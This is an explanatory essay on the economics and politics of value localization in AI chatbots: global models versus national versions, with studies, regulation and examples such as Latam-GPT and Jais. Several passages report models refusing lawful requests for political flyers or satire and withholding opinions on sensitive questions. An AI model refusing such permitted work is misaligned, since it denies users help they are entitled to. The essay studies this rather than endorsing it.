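# One Global AI Model or Local Versions: The Market Incentives Behind Model Values

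## What it means to give a model local values

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then generate text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the companies that make them sell the same models in countries with different laws, politics and moral norms. A company can offer a *global model*, which follows the same behaviour rules in every market, or a *local version*, which is a model or product whose behaviour on moral, political and cultural questions has been changed for one country or region. Changing a model's values for a particular market is called *value localization*.

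Suppose three people, in London, Bangkok and Riyadh, each ask a chatbot for a protest flyer criticising their king. The three replies might differ only in language. They might also differ in facts, since the kings have different records and Thailand enforces a law against insulting the monarch. They might differ in emphasis, if one flyer opens with the cost of the palace and another with a warning about arrest. If the users then ask whether the protest is worth joining, the chatbot might give them different opinions. It might also write the London flyer but refuse to write the other two.

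Something close to this already happens without anyone building three versions. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. The models refused 14% of requests about the five places that have no laws against criticising authority or rarely enforce them, and 34% of requests about the five that enforce such laws. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law when it declined to criticise the Thai king. According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Charles III but not against the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. The ten models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, and they tended to cite legal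 danger rather than any merit in the government.

But the Board sent every request in English from an Australian address, so the refusals varied with the subject of the request rather than the user's country. A Londoner who asked for a flyer about the Thai king would presumably have met the same refusal. These were global models with uneven values, whereas a local version would treat the Londoner and a Bangkok resident differently.

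### Language, knowledge and values

*Model values* here means the stable patterns in what a model endorses, refuses, stresses or leaves out on moral, political and cultural questions. The term need not imply that a model holds convictions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly, in a way researchers can measure. They separate questions that call for a judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") from questions of fact ("What is the current immigration rate?"). For a topic T, they ask a model many questions x of the first kind and estimate the probability that each answer y takes a stance s (support, neutral or oppose). The model's value on the topic is the average of those probabilities, v(T) = E[p(s | x, y, T)]. This score is useful, but it doesn't record refusals or omissions separately, and governments often care most about those.

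Translation and local knowledge are different from local values. A French speaker who asks when the tax year ends needs an answer in French and the right date for France, or for Haiti, but no moral judgement. Models still get this wrong quite often. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on such questions without naming a country. In languages other than English, about half of the responses contained the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from chance overlap between countries. The bias was larger in models after instruction tuning (training to follow requests) than before it.

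*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) proposes that universal questions get the same answer in every language and culture-specific questions get different ones. This rule works for questions about tax years, but people disagree about whether gay rights are a universal or a culture-specific question. Someone who thinks gay rights are human rights will want one answer everywhere, while a government that treats them as a matter of national custom will want its own.

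Plain facts can also carry a position. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) notes that Russian media stress who controls territory in Ukraine, while Ukrainian media stress who holds it under international law. A chatbot that says which country a disputed town belongs to has to choose one of these standards. Models also absorb values through language, because they learn each language from what people have published in it. Waight, Yang and colleagues had annotators compare Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. The annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language leaned further towards the government where the press was less free. Adding a language can therefore shift a model's values without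 anyone intending it.

A model can be fluent in a language without reflecting the values of the people who speak it. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with global models and found that the Indian-language models were no closer to Indian values or practices, and sometimes further away.

A model that refuses a question may also look ignorant when it is not. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 26 models with opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For the most sensitive questions, the study also recorded which answer a model was leaning towards when it refused. Those withheld answers matched local opinion better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The gap is small and holds only on average, but it suggests that some of what looks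 like missing local knowledge is a trained habit of refusing.

### Where a developer can change behaviour

*Pretraining data.* Pretraining is the long first run in which a model learns to predict text, and it supplies the model's facts and much of its slant. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how the Latvian company Tilde sorted Russian-language documents into 200 topic clusters and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the text that survives online is one-sided. They concede that the model may have lost some social and cultural nuance through heavy filtering. They did not test its political leanings, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

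Better evidence that such choices matter comes from Waight and colleagues, who gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, and the effect carried over to other languages. Data choices can therefore strongly affect a model's answers, but a developer cannot easily confine the effects to one topic or country. Users cannot see these choices unless the developer discloses them.

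*Post-training.* After pretraining, developers train a model on smaller, selected sets of examples, at far lower cost. Bhatia and colleagues found that the first stage, in which the model imitates sample answers, largely sets its values. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the shift occurring in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a synthetic set of task instructions instead moved it 15 points towards supporting immigration. The later stage, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed its values little unless the two answers in a pair clearly differed in theirs.

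Post-training can target a chosen topic, so it is well suited to making a local version of a model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was using it on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, together with the Emirati AI company G42. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. Post-training is not perfectly precise, though. In one open model that Zahraei and colleagues followed through successive stages of post-training, refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave hardly changed after the second stage. Users see the opinion or the refusal without any label showing where it came from.

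The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can write a rule in ordinary words, apply it in one country and withdraw it the same afternoon, but it cannot use the prompt to supply knowledge or judgement that the model lacks. *Fluent but Foreign* reports that prompting did little to bring models closer to Indian values. Zahraei and colleagues had partial success by asking how an average citizen of a country would respond. This drew out some withheld answers but did not help where the model was already wrong about local opinion. System prompts are also usually hidden. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that even customers who reach a model through its programming interface (API) may be unable to see the provider's instructions and filters.

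An output filter is separate software that blocks or rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. On ChatGPT's website, a reply seems to reach the user only if the model produces it and a second system does not flag it, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Filters suit bans because they can block a topic in one country and allow it in another, but they are poor at changing the balance of an argument.

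Filters can be the most visible method or among the least visible, depending on whether the company tells users about them. Albergotti reported that OpenAI would keep offering its ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE and planned to inform users when local law restricted an answer. OpenAI's published policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), promises such notices and allows localization to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Some differences between products are not disclosed. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both their websites and their APIs. One automated judge classified 18% of website replies as moderated for both products, compared with 9% of API replies for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Neither company discloses a difference. The sample is small and the raters often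 disagreed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

*Withdrawn features.* A company can also remove a feature or block a whole subject. After AI Forensics, which published *(S)elected Moderation*, had exposed errors in Microsoft Copilot's election answers, and the European Commission had asked for information, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse election questions. Users lose the accurate answers along with the bad ones, but they can see that something is missing. Features can also vary by country for reasons unrelated to values. Organisations that have ChatGPT's computing done inside the UAE go without image generation and newer models, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

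*A separate model.* The most thorough option is to build or retrain a model for the market. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, surveyed Southeast Asian projects and found that most developers fine-tune a foreign model (train it further on local examples) because building one from scratch costs too much. They risk inheriting the slant they hoped to escape. Even the first SEA-LION, which Singapore's national AI programme pretrained from scratch, learned from a corpus that was 64% English and 13% Southeast Asian languages. In principle, a separate model gives its maker the most control, and users can tell from the name that it is a different product, though not what values it has. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, had the widest gap between how often it refused sensitive questions and how often it refused harmless ones.

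An outsider who sees two different answers can seldom tell which of these methods produced them, or whether a ministry demanded a refusal or nobody intended it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) queried 15 models from 12 countries in 13 languages for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded German political statements at a 74% higher relative rate over an Indian connection than over a Brazilian one, but the researchers could not observe the cause. The Oversight Board also could not say whether training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions caused its results.

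### Who wants what

Consumers mostly want help in their own language. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who use AI to get things done and never ask it about politics. Some consumers will care about a chatbot's outlook, and those who dislike the official one may turn to open models they can run on their own machines.

Business customers have a more definite interest in a model's values. Broestl, Lange and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (2025) that an assistant's outlook influences a firm's decisions and culture, so the firm should choose that outlook deliberately. Their example is a political consultancy that wants a neoconservative assistant. A firm with access to fine-tuning can sometimes make that change, but employees who only have a chat window cannot. This demand varies by customer rather than by country, which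 complicates any plan to sell one set of values per national market.

Governments act as regulators, buyers and funders. As regulators, they can require or forbid content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that oblige companies to restrict politically sensitive material, and it distinguishes these mandates from bias that a model inherits from its data. As buyers and funders, governments want what they call sovereign AI, meaning here AI that a state controls or has built to its requirements. In *Sovereign Large Language Models*, Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) list their motives as less dependence on foreign technology, data that stays in the country, better results on local tasks, and the preservation of language and culture. Only some of these motives concern values, and a state might achieve most of the others without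 changing a model's opinions. G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, suggested that countries may have to rely on open-source models for particular government services when other options cost too much (Fortune, 2025).

The third role is home government to the developer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* observes that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. Home governments also have an interest in whose models other countries build on, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the choice of base model in Southeast Asia could become another area of rivalry between the United States and China. The companies want to reach as many markets as possible, maintain few versions and avoid scandal. Those aims conflict when a large customer asks for a political line that would embarrass the company at home.

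These interests have led to three positions. Some people favour a single global model, some favour versions or locally built models with each country's own values, and others favour a common core with a limited set of local changes. They disagree about what a local version costs, whether customers want one, what governments can compel, what the history of social platforms shows, and whether competition makes models' values more alike or more different.

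## The case for one global model

The argument for selling one product everywhere is older than AI. In its best-known version, *The globalization of markets* (1983), Harvard Business School professor Theodore Levitt used the example of washing machines to argue that companies should sell an identical product in every country. Adapting a product costs money, so a company that doesn't adapt can charge less. Levitt thought most customers would then give up their local preferences, even ones they had sincerely described to market researchers.

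Levitt's main example was Hoover, which had an underused washing machine factory in Britain in the 1960s and asked people across Europe what they wanted. The British wanted to load the machine from the top, while the Germans wanted a stainless steel drum and a fast spin. Meeting just a few of these national preferences would have added $18.20 to the cost of each machine. Small, slow Italian machines were gaining customers in every country, including West Germany, because they were cheap. Levitt concluded that Hoover should have made one simple machine and sold it for a little under $280.

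The example proves less than Levitt wanted. Leading Italian brands sold for as little as $159 at home, so Hoover's plain machine would still have been far from the cheapest. The best-selling automatic machines in West Germany were by far the most expensive ones, which closely suited German tastes. Levitt attributed their success to heavy advertising, but perhaps Germans simply liked them. Even in the original article, he accepted adaptation once a company had tried hard to avoid it, and a year later he admitted to the *Financial Times* that he was exaggerating.

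Half of Levitt's argument fits language models well, because training a model is expensive and offering it in one more country costs comparatively little. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, according to *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (Vota, 2025), and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million. A company that trained a new model from scratch for every market would pay a similar amount each time, with fewer customers to cover it.

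Wayan Vota, who co-founded ICTworks, a website about technology in developing countries, reaches the same conclusion as Levitt. He thinks global models are better than national ones for about 90% of uses, such as diagnosing patients or advising farmers, because their makers spread research costs across the world. He compares the roughly $2 billion for Europe's EuroHPC computing project with the more than $100 billion that four American companies spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in six months. The 90% is a guess, though, and few of his examples depend on a model's values. His success story is a telemedicine service that halved the time to diagnosis using global models tuned to local conditions. Vota is defending a shared base model, and he is happy for people to customize what they build on it.

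The other half of Levitt's argument fits AI models badly. Hoover would have paid its $18.20 on every machine, while a company that changes a model's values through post-training pays mostly once, and each extra user adds almost nothing to the cost. When some people predicted that computer-controlled factories would make many varieties of a product as cheaply as one, Levitt replied that a plant making a single standard line would always be cheaper. That is probably true of models too, but the saving could be very small. Its size depends on the cost of testing and upkeep, which also determines when an extra version pays for itself. Levitt also relied on low prices to overcome local tastes, but a company can't discount a free chatbot, so it would have to win people over with a better model.

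Economies of scale give a company a strong reason to use one expensive base model in all its markets, but only a weak reason to give that model the same values everywhere.

### The strictest rule, applied everywhere

Regulation might be a better reason to offer one global model. A company that has changed its product to satisfy one large market may find it easiest to sell the changed product everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), named after the European Union's capital. Companies follow the EU's rules abroad for their own convenience, so the EU doesn't have to force other countries to adopt them.

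Bradford gives five conditions for this in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). The market must be too big for companies to abandon. The state must have institutions that can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move abroad to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, production must be "non-divisible", meaning that the company can't split it between markets or doesn't find it worthwhile to.

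That last condition matters most, because it explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide while others take advantage of laxer rules where they exist. The obstacle to splitting may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It may be technical, as when engineers build privacy protection into the design of a product. Sometimes a company could split production but would lose too much in economies of scale, and sometimes it wants one brand with one standard.

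Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft of the EU's AI Act a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They expected a partial effect, strongest for products like medical devices, where a company runs expensive safety studies on one design and then sells it globally. They thought the effect might also reach foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

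Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea here is the fork, the point in development where one market's version separates from the version for the rest. If a rule requires different training data, the fork comes early and the company has to train and maintain two systems. If fine-tuning, a filter or an on-screen notice is enough, the fork comes late and the second version is cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe but not elsewhere. Sorting customers by market is also cheap. Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulators to accept a good-faith effort, such as checking a user's IP address.

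This is the weak point in the case for a global model, because versions with different values mostly diverge late in development. In 2022 it was unclear how far fine-tuning could change a large model's behaviour, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged. There is much less doubt now, given how quickly fine-tuning shifted the small model that Bhatia and colleagues studied. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI among the companies that already sell localized deployment of models. These offers mainly concern where a model runs and who controls the data, but as Siegmann and Anderljung point out, a company that already runs separate versions has less reason to keep them the same.

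Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", meaning that companies can offer different versions in different countries. Splitting a social network by country makes it less useful because people join it to reach each other, but a chatbot user loses nothing if someone in another country gets a different answer. Crum's argument is convincing for applications but less so for the base models underneath them, because training costs still favour sharing one model across countries.

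There is some later evidence of a Brussels effect in AI, but it is limited. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% have a formal AI governance framework, and about half of those mention the AI Act. Of the companies that mention it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, which comes to roughly a hundred companies. Citing a law is also much easier than changing a product to comply with it. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that separate governance systems for each market may prove too complex and risky, but it also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

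The EU has meanwhile become less insistent on its rules. According to Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, Allison and Rugova call American trade pressure on EU technology rules a "Washington Pull". If companies follow EU rules worldwide only because it suits them, they can stop doing so when their interests change.

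Even a strong Brussels effect might do little to make model values uniform. Crum shows that most of the AI Act concerns procedure, requiring companies to manage risks, keep records and document their choices. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, explains that an AI lab writing its first safety report under the EU's code of practice can prepare one for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also use. A shared report would standardize the lab's paperwork, but its model may still answer questions about the monarchy differently in Bangkok and London.

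A company that meets the strictest safety standard usually meets the weaker ones too, but rules about values can't always be ranked by strictness. If two neighbouring governments each require a chatbot to say that a disputed province is theirs, no single answer will satisfy both. Siegmann and Anderljung accept that incompatible laws can make separate versions necessary.

### Consistency and human rights

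Even if local versions cost nothing to make, there would still be reasons to prefer a global model. Suppose a multinational company builds a staff assistant on someone else's model. It tests the assistant, writes instructions to suit the model's behavior and trains its employees to use it. If the model behaves differently in Jakarta, the company has to repeat some of that work, and it may have to explain to its Indonesian staff why they get different advice on reporting harassment. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another. Customers would presumably face the same cost, on a smaller scale, if one supplier's model had different peculiarities in each country. But this is an argument for letting each customer choose one version and keep it, which a supplier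 could do while still selling several.

Reputation is a more general worry. Siegmann and Anderljung note that Nestlé was criticized for making and selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies are especially exposed to complaints about double standards from the press and their own employees. Bradford similarly says that some companies cannot risk suggesting that they take better care of Europeans than of other customers. Chatbots are easy to compare, because anyone can ask the same question in two countries and publish the answers side by side.

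Users also move between countries. A Saudi student in London could reasonably get the British version because of where she is, or the Saudi version because of where she opened her account. Neither choice is obviously right, and her chatbot might express different opinions after a flight home. Users can also get another country's version without travelling by using a VPN, which makes their internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. A regulator may well be satisfied if the company keeps most people on their local version, but the company would then be restricting mainly those users who don't know how to get around it.

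The human-rights argument is the most serious of these. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". On this view, a Thai reader has the same right as a British one to a frank answer about the Thai king, and a company that builds a more deferential version for Thailand helps deny Thai readers that right. A company with one rule for everyone can also more easily refuse governments that ask for exceptions, because once it has made an exception for one government, it has to explain to the next why it won't make another.

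Bradford's theory needs a similar argument. If companies simply adopted the strictest rule, they might apply China's restrictions on speech to the whole world. She says they don't because they want consumers to associate them with European values, and because the public they serve finds Chinese digital authoritarianism unacceptable. This explains why a company would not export Chinese rules, but not why it would refuse to follow them in China, which would require it to care more about the principle than about the market.

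A global model can also make censorship worse. In the Oversight Board's test, caution about strict laws elsewhere had spread to Australia, where the requests were legal. Someone who values free expression might reasonably prefer a restriction that applies only in Thailand to one that applies everywhere. The human-rights case therefore supports a global model only if the company chooses a more permissive common rule and doesn't tighten it under pressure.

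Some developers publish common rules. Besides OpenAI's localization policy, examples include Anthropic's single constitution for its Claude models and Google's single set of policy guidelines for the Gemini app. A single document doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour, though. Lipphardt and colleagues recorded uneven refusals from Gemini.

### The monoculture objection

These arguments hold only if the common values are good, or at least if people in other countries have reason to accept them. Critics reply that a global model is really a local model from another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured American bias on factual questions. The same bias would be harder to notice on moral questions, because nobody can look up the correct local answer.

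Critics of the Brussels effect make a similar complaint about law. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) endorses the charge that the EU spreads rules to people who had no part in making them, without regard for local conditions. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating corporate compliance as proof that European values deserve to govern everyone. That objection seems right, since a company may adopt a rule worldwide because it is cheap to do so, whether or not the rule is just. The complaint is stronger against an AI developer, because no electorate chose it.

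A shared model can spread errors as well as values. Hopkins and colleagues list homogenization and "reduced optionality" (fewer real alternatives) among the ways AI supply chains cause harm. They also argue that these chains lack the redundancy that would help people isolate and correct failures. If one model misjudges when a patient should see a doctor, every clinic that relies on it may make the same mistake at the same time.

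A developer with one global model can correct a mistake everywhere at once, and people in many countries are looking for mistakes in it. Someone has to choose the values of local versions too, and that may be a ministry rather than the public. So the alternatives also have faults, but a user in Nairobi still has no say over a model made in San Francisco. She is better protected if she can switch to a model with a different outlook, which she can do only if competing models differ enough.

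### What has to be true

The case for one global model is strongest for the base model, and it extends to values only if several other conditions hold. Local versions would have to cost far more than their training alone, perhaps because the developer must retest every version after each update, or because one embarrassing comparison between versions can damage its reputation everywhere. Most customers would have to care more about a model's ability than its opinions, as Levitt's buyers supposedly cared more about price than spin speed. Governments would have to tolerate the common rules, or demand so little that a company could comply without changing the model's values.

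The developer must also be prepared to lose some markets. If it will change the model's values for any large enough customer, its global model is only a default. And it needs common values that it can defend to people who live under different laws and never agreed to those values. Cheap post-training makes all of this harder, because a company that could easily give a government its own version can no longer claim that doing so is impossible.

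## The case for national versions and locally built models

Supporters of national models complain first that existing models work poorly outside the United States and Europe. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, says the widely used models are less relevant to people in many parts of the world and often give them wrong or useless answers. Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, gives the example of someone in Senegal whose chatbot describes the country through the French language and colonial history. Some of that description may be false, which better data could fix, but the rest may be a French interpretation of true events, which fact-checking could not turn into a Senegalese one.

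Steibel also wants people in developing countries to make technology rather than only buy it. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, made a similar point when he launched a Latin American model in February 2026, according to Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotion agency. But a country can gain engineers without getting a model that reflects its values. The case for local values depends on two narrower claims, that populations disagree about moral and political questions and that a company selling one product to all of them will mostly serve the largest group.

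### The tastes of the majority

Joel Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999), a study of American radio, offers a theory for the second claim. Suppose a station needs 200 regular listeners to cover its costs, and a town has 900 rock fans and 100 jazz fans. The rock fans can support four stations and the jazz fans none, even if every one of them would listen all day. The jazz fans would get a station if another 100 jazz fans moved to town, but not if 1,000 rock fans did. The products available to you depend on how many other people share your tastes, an effect Waldfogel calls a preference externality.

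The published version, Waldfogel (2003), covers 247 radio markets, where black and white listeners had sharply different preferences. Markets with more black residents had more stations aimed at them, and a larger share of black residents listened. A larger white population did not help black listeners and may have hurt them slightly.

A related study, *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, explains how a majority can harm a minority. When fixed costs keep the number of products small, groups with very different tastes each push the same product toward what they prefer. Suppose a town's only newspaper gives each group space in proportion to its numbers. A group of 400 among 1,000 readers gets 40% of the pages. If 3,000 new readers join the majority, the same 400 people get 10%.

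A global chatbot is like that newspaper. It can reply in any language, but if it has one set of values, it needs one default answer when someone asks whether to move an elderly mother into a care home. A company that adjusts this answer to please its users as a whole will mostly tailor it to the largest group, or to the users who pay most.

The comparison with radio is limited because a station costs a lot relative to the audience in one town, while post-training is cheap. A developer might therefore find it worthwhile to serve a much smaller group. Waldfogel also expected satellite and internet services to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because a larger market can gather enough of them. For AI models, that would produce versions for like-minded people across many countries, but not necessarily a version for each country.

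### Whose survey answers the models match

The claim that populations differ is easier to test, because pollsters have asked people in many countries the same questions about values, and researchers can ask a model those questions too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with the 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model 47 of the survey's questions in English, 20 times each, and used its most common answer to each question. On a question with R possible answers, the match between a person p and a model m is 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R, where a_p and a_m are the positions of their answers on the scale. If the person chooses 2 out of 5 and the model chooses 4, the score is 0.6. Each person's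 overall score is the average across questions.

The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. The gap was about 0.09, or a little under half a point on a five-point scale. The models also matched richer and better-educated people more closely, but these and other social differences did not explain the gaps between countries.

The national differences are real but smaller than the differences between models. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.745 across the whole sample and GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. Even two models from the French company Mistral were further apart than Sweden and Bulgaria. A Bulgarian might therefore gain more by switching chatbots than by waiting for a Bulgarian version of her current one. However, a high score doesn't prove that a model shares people's values, because choosing middling answers, which are never very far from anyone's,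 raises a model's score.

Evidence from the rest of the world is less precise. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries and found them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 88 countries and 12 models, many of them small or old. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from China, were all on the self-expression side.

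Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how easily these positions move. Changing the tone of the instructions shifted one model by 2.4 units, roughly the distance between some countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, variation from rewording and chance exceeded the differences between models. Several studies have found the general Western lean, but a claim that some model is closer to the Dutch than to the Danes deserves little trust. Survey scores are also only indirect evidence of the advice a model would give about an elderly mother.

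### Buying a version or building one

A government that wants a closer match can buy a version from a global developer, as the UAE is doing with ChatGPT. A local organisation can instead retrain an open-weight model.

Saudi Arabia has combined the two approaches. HUMAIN, an AI company that belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that the 428-billion-parameter model, humain-m3, is based on MiniMax's open-weight model, with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. HUMAIN said humain-m3 had the highest average score of the leading models tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure understanding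 and reasoning in Arabic, so the scores don't show whether the model's opinions are any more Saudi than those of the MiniMax model.

Latam-GPT is a clearer case of local retraining. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the project, and more than 30 institutions contributed text. The text includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025). The model cost $550,000, mostly funded by the Development Bank of Latin America, according to Euronews (2026). That is under 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, because Meta had already paid to train the base model.

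CENIA started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and continued its pretraining on Latin American data. It then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and handle regional tasks. The training data came to 300 billion tokens, according to Florez's slides, *Latam GPT* (2026). The project offers the model to governments, universities and companies as a base to build on, not as a rival to ChatGPT. At the launch, Boric complained that much more information exists on European history than on Latin American history (IntelliNews, *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*). His complaint is about knowledge and emphasis, as are most of the changes CENIA describes.

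The UAE used to adapt foreign models and now has its own base. Some of the early Arabic models in Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* were adapted from Meta's Llama 2. In December 2025 MBZUAI (2025), an AI university in Abu Dhabi, announced Jais 2, which it had built from scratch with the Emirati company Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras. Jais 3 followed in October 2026. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3»* (2026) describes six open language models with 900 million to 375 billion parameters, and a speech model that transcribes the dialects of 19 Arab countries. MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 built them all on K2 Horizon, a fully open family of models that the university had released in September. Emirati money presumably paid for both the base and the adaptation.

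The advertised improvements in Jais 3 are mostly linguistic. But the makers of Jais 2 also based its safety rules on regional norms of communication instead of Western assumptions, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do*. Such rules are much closer to value localization than better transcription is.

In Russia, large companies have retrained Chinese models for their own products. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. T-Bank built T-Pro and T-Lite on successive generations of Qwen, and MTS AI did the same with Cotype. These companies all rely on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so it is hard to separate commercial models from state ones. The state-controlled bank Sber says it trains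 its GigaChat model from scratch, though its engineers modelled the design on China's DeepSeek.

### What a retrained model keeps

Brookings warns that a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's cultural biases and technical choices, such as how it splits words into pieces. A developer who builds on Llama or Qwen for their general abilities cannot easily avoid them.

The inherited outlook can change, though, as it did when Waight and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on Chinese state media. Presumably, a retrained model picks up new values on the subjects its new data cover and keeps the old ones elsewhere. Latam-GPT may have learned a lot about Latin American politics and still give a Californian answer about care homes if its new data included no examples about families.

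Builders can inherit less American bias by starting from the pretrained version of a model, before its developer trained it to follow requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more of this bias after that training than before it. Builders who start there need many sample answers to do that training themselves. If they save money by having an American chatbot write the answers, they may reintroduce the bias.

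Training on local text doesn't guarantee local values either. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues in which even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western cultural assumptions when prompted in Arabic. The Indian-language models in *Fluent but Foreign* were no closer to Indian values than global models were.

Chinese law makes developers restrict political content, so a Russian model built on Qwen could keep Qwen's caution about Chinese leaders even if no one in Russia wants it. But a company that builds on Chinese weights doesn't necessarily start with the values of the Chinese public. The three small Qwen 2.5 models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, from the generation Yandex used, fell on the self-expression side of the map with GPT-4o. The simplest way to find out what retraining has changed is to give the base model and the local model the same survey, and compare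 their answers with those of the people they are supposed to represent.

### Governments, citizens and minorities

A builder can also change a model's values but choose the wrong ones. Russia's new AI law offers support to developers if, among other conditions, their models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree lists those values, and Kuteynikov and Popovets report that officials plan to turn the list into a benchmark. A model could pass this test while disagreeing with most Russians, because examiners would compare its answers with the decree rather than with a survey of public opinion.

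Refusals raise the same worry. In the Middle Eastern tests by Zahraei and colleagues, the answers that models withheld were, if anything, closer to local opinion. A government that demands more refusals in the name of local values may therefore get a model that reflects its citizens' views less closely.

Supporters can reply that a company in San Francisco has no mandate from these citizens, while a government may have one. This argument is fair for Chile but weak for the UAE, whose rulers don't face elections. Even an elected government's mandate to pass laws doesn't extend to deciding how a chatbot describes the opposition. But a local builder doesn't have to be a government. The Masakhane Research Foundation, which Marivate co-founded, has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, and local communities manage its research.

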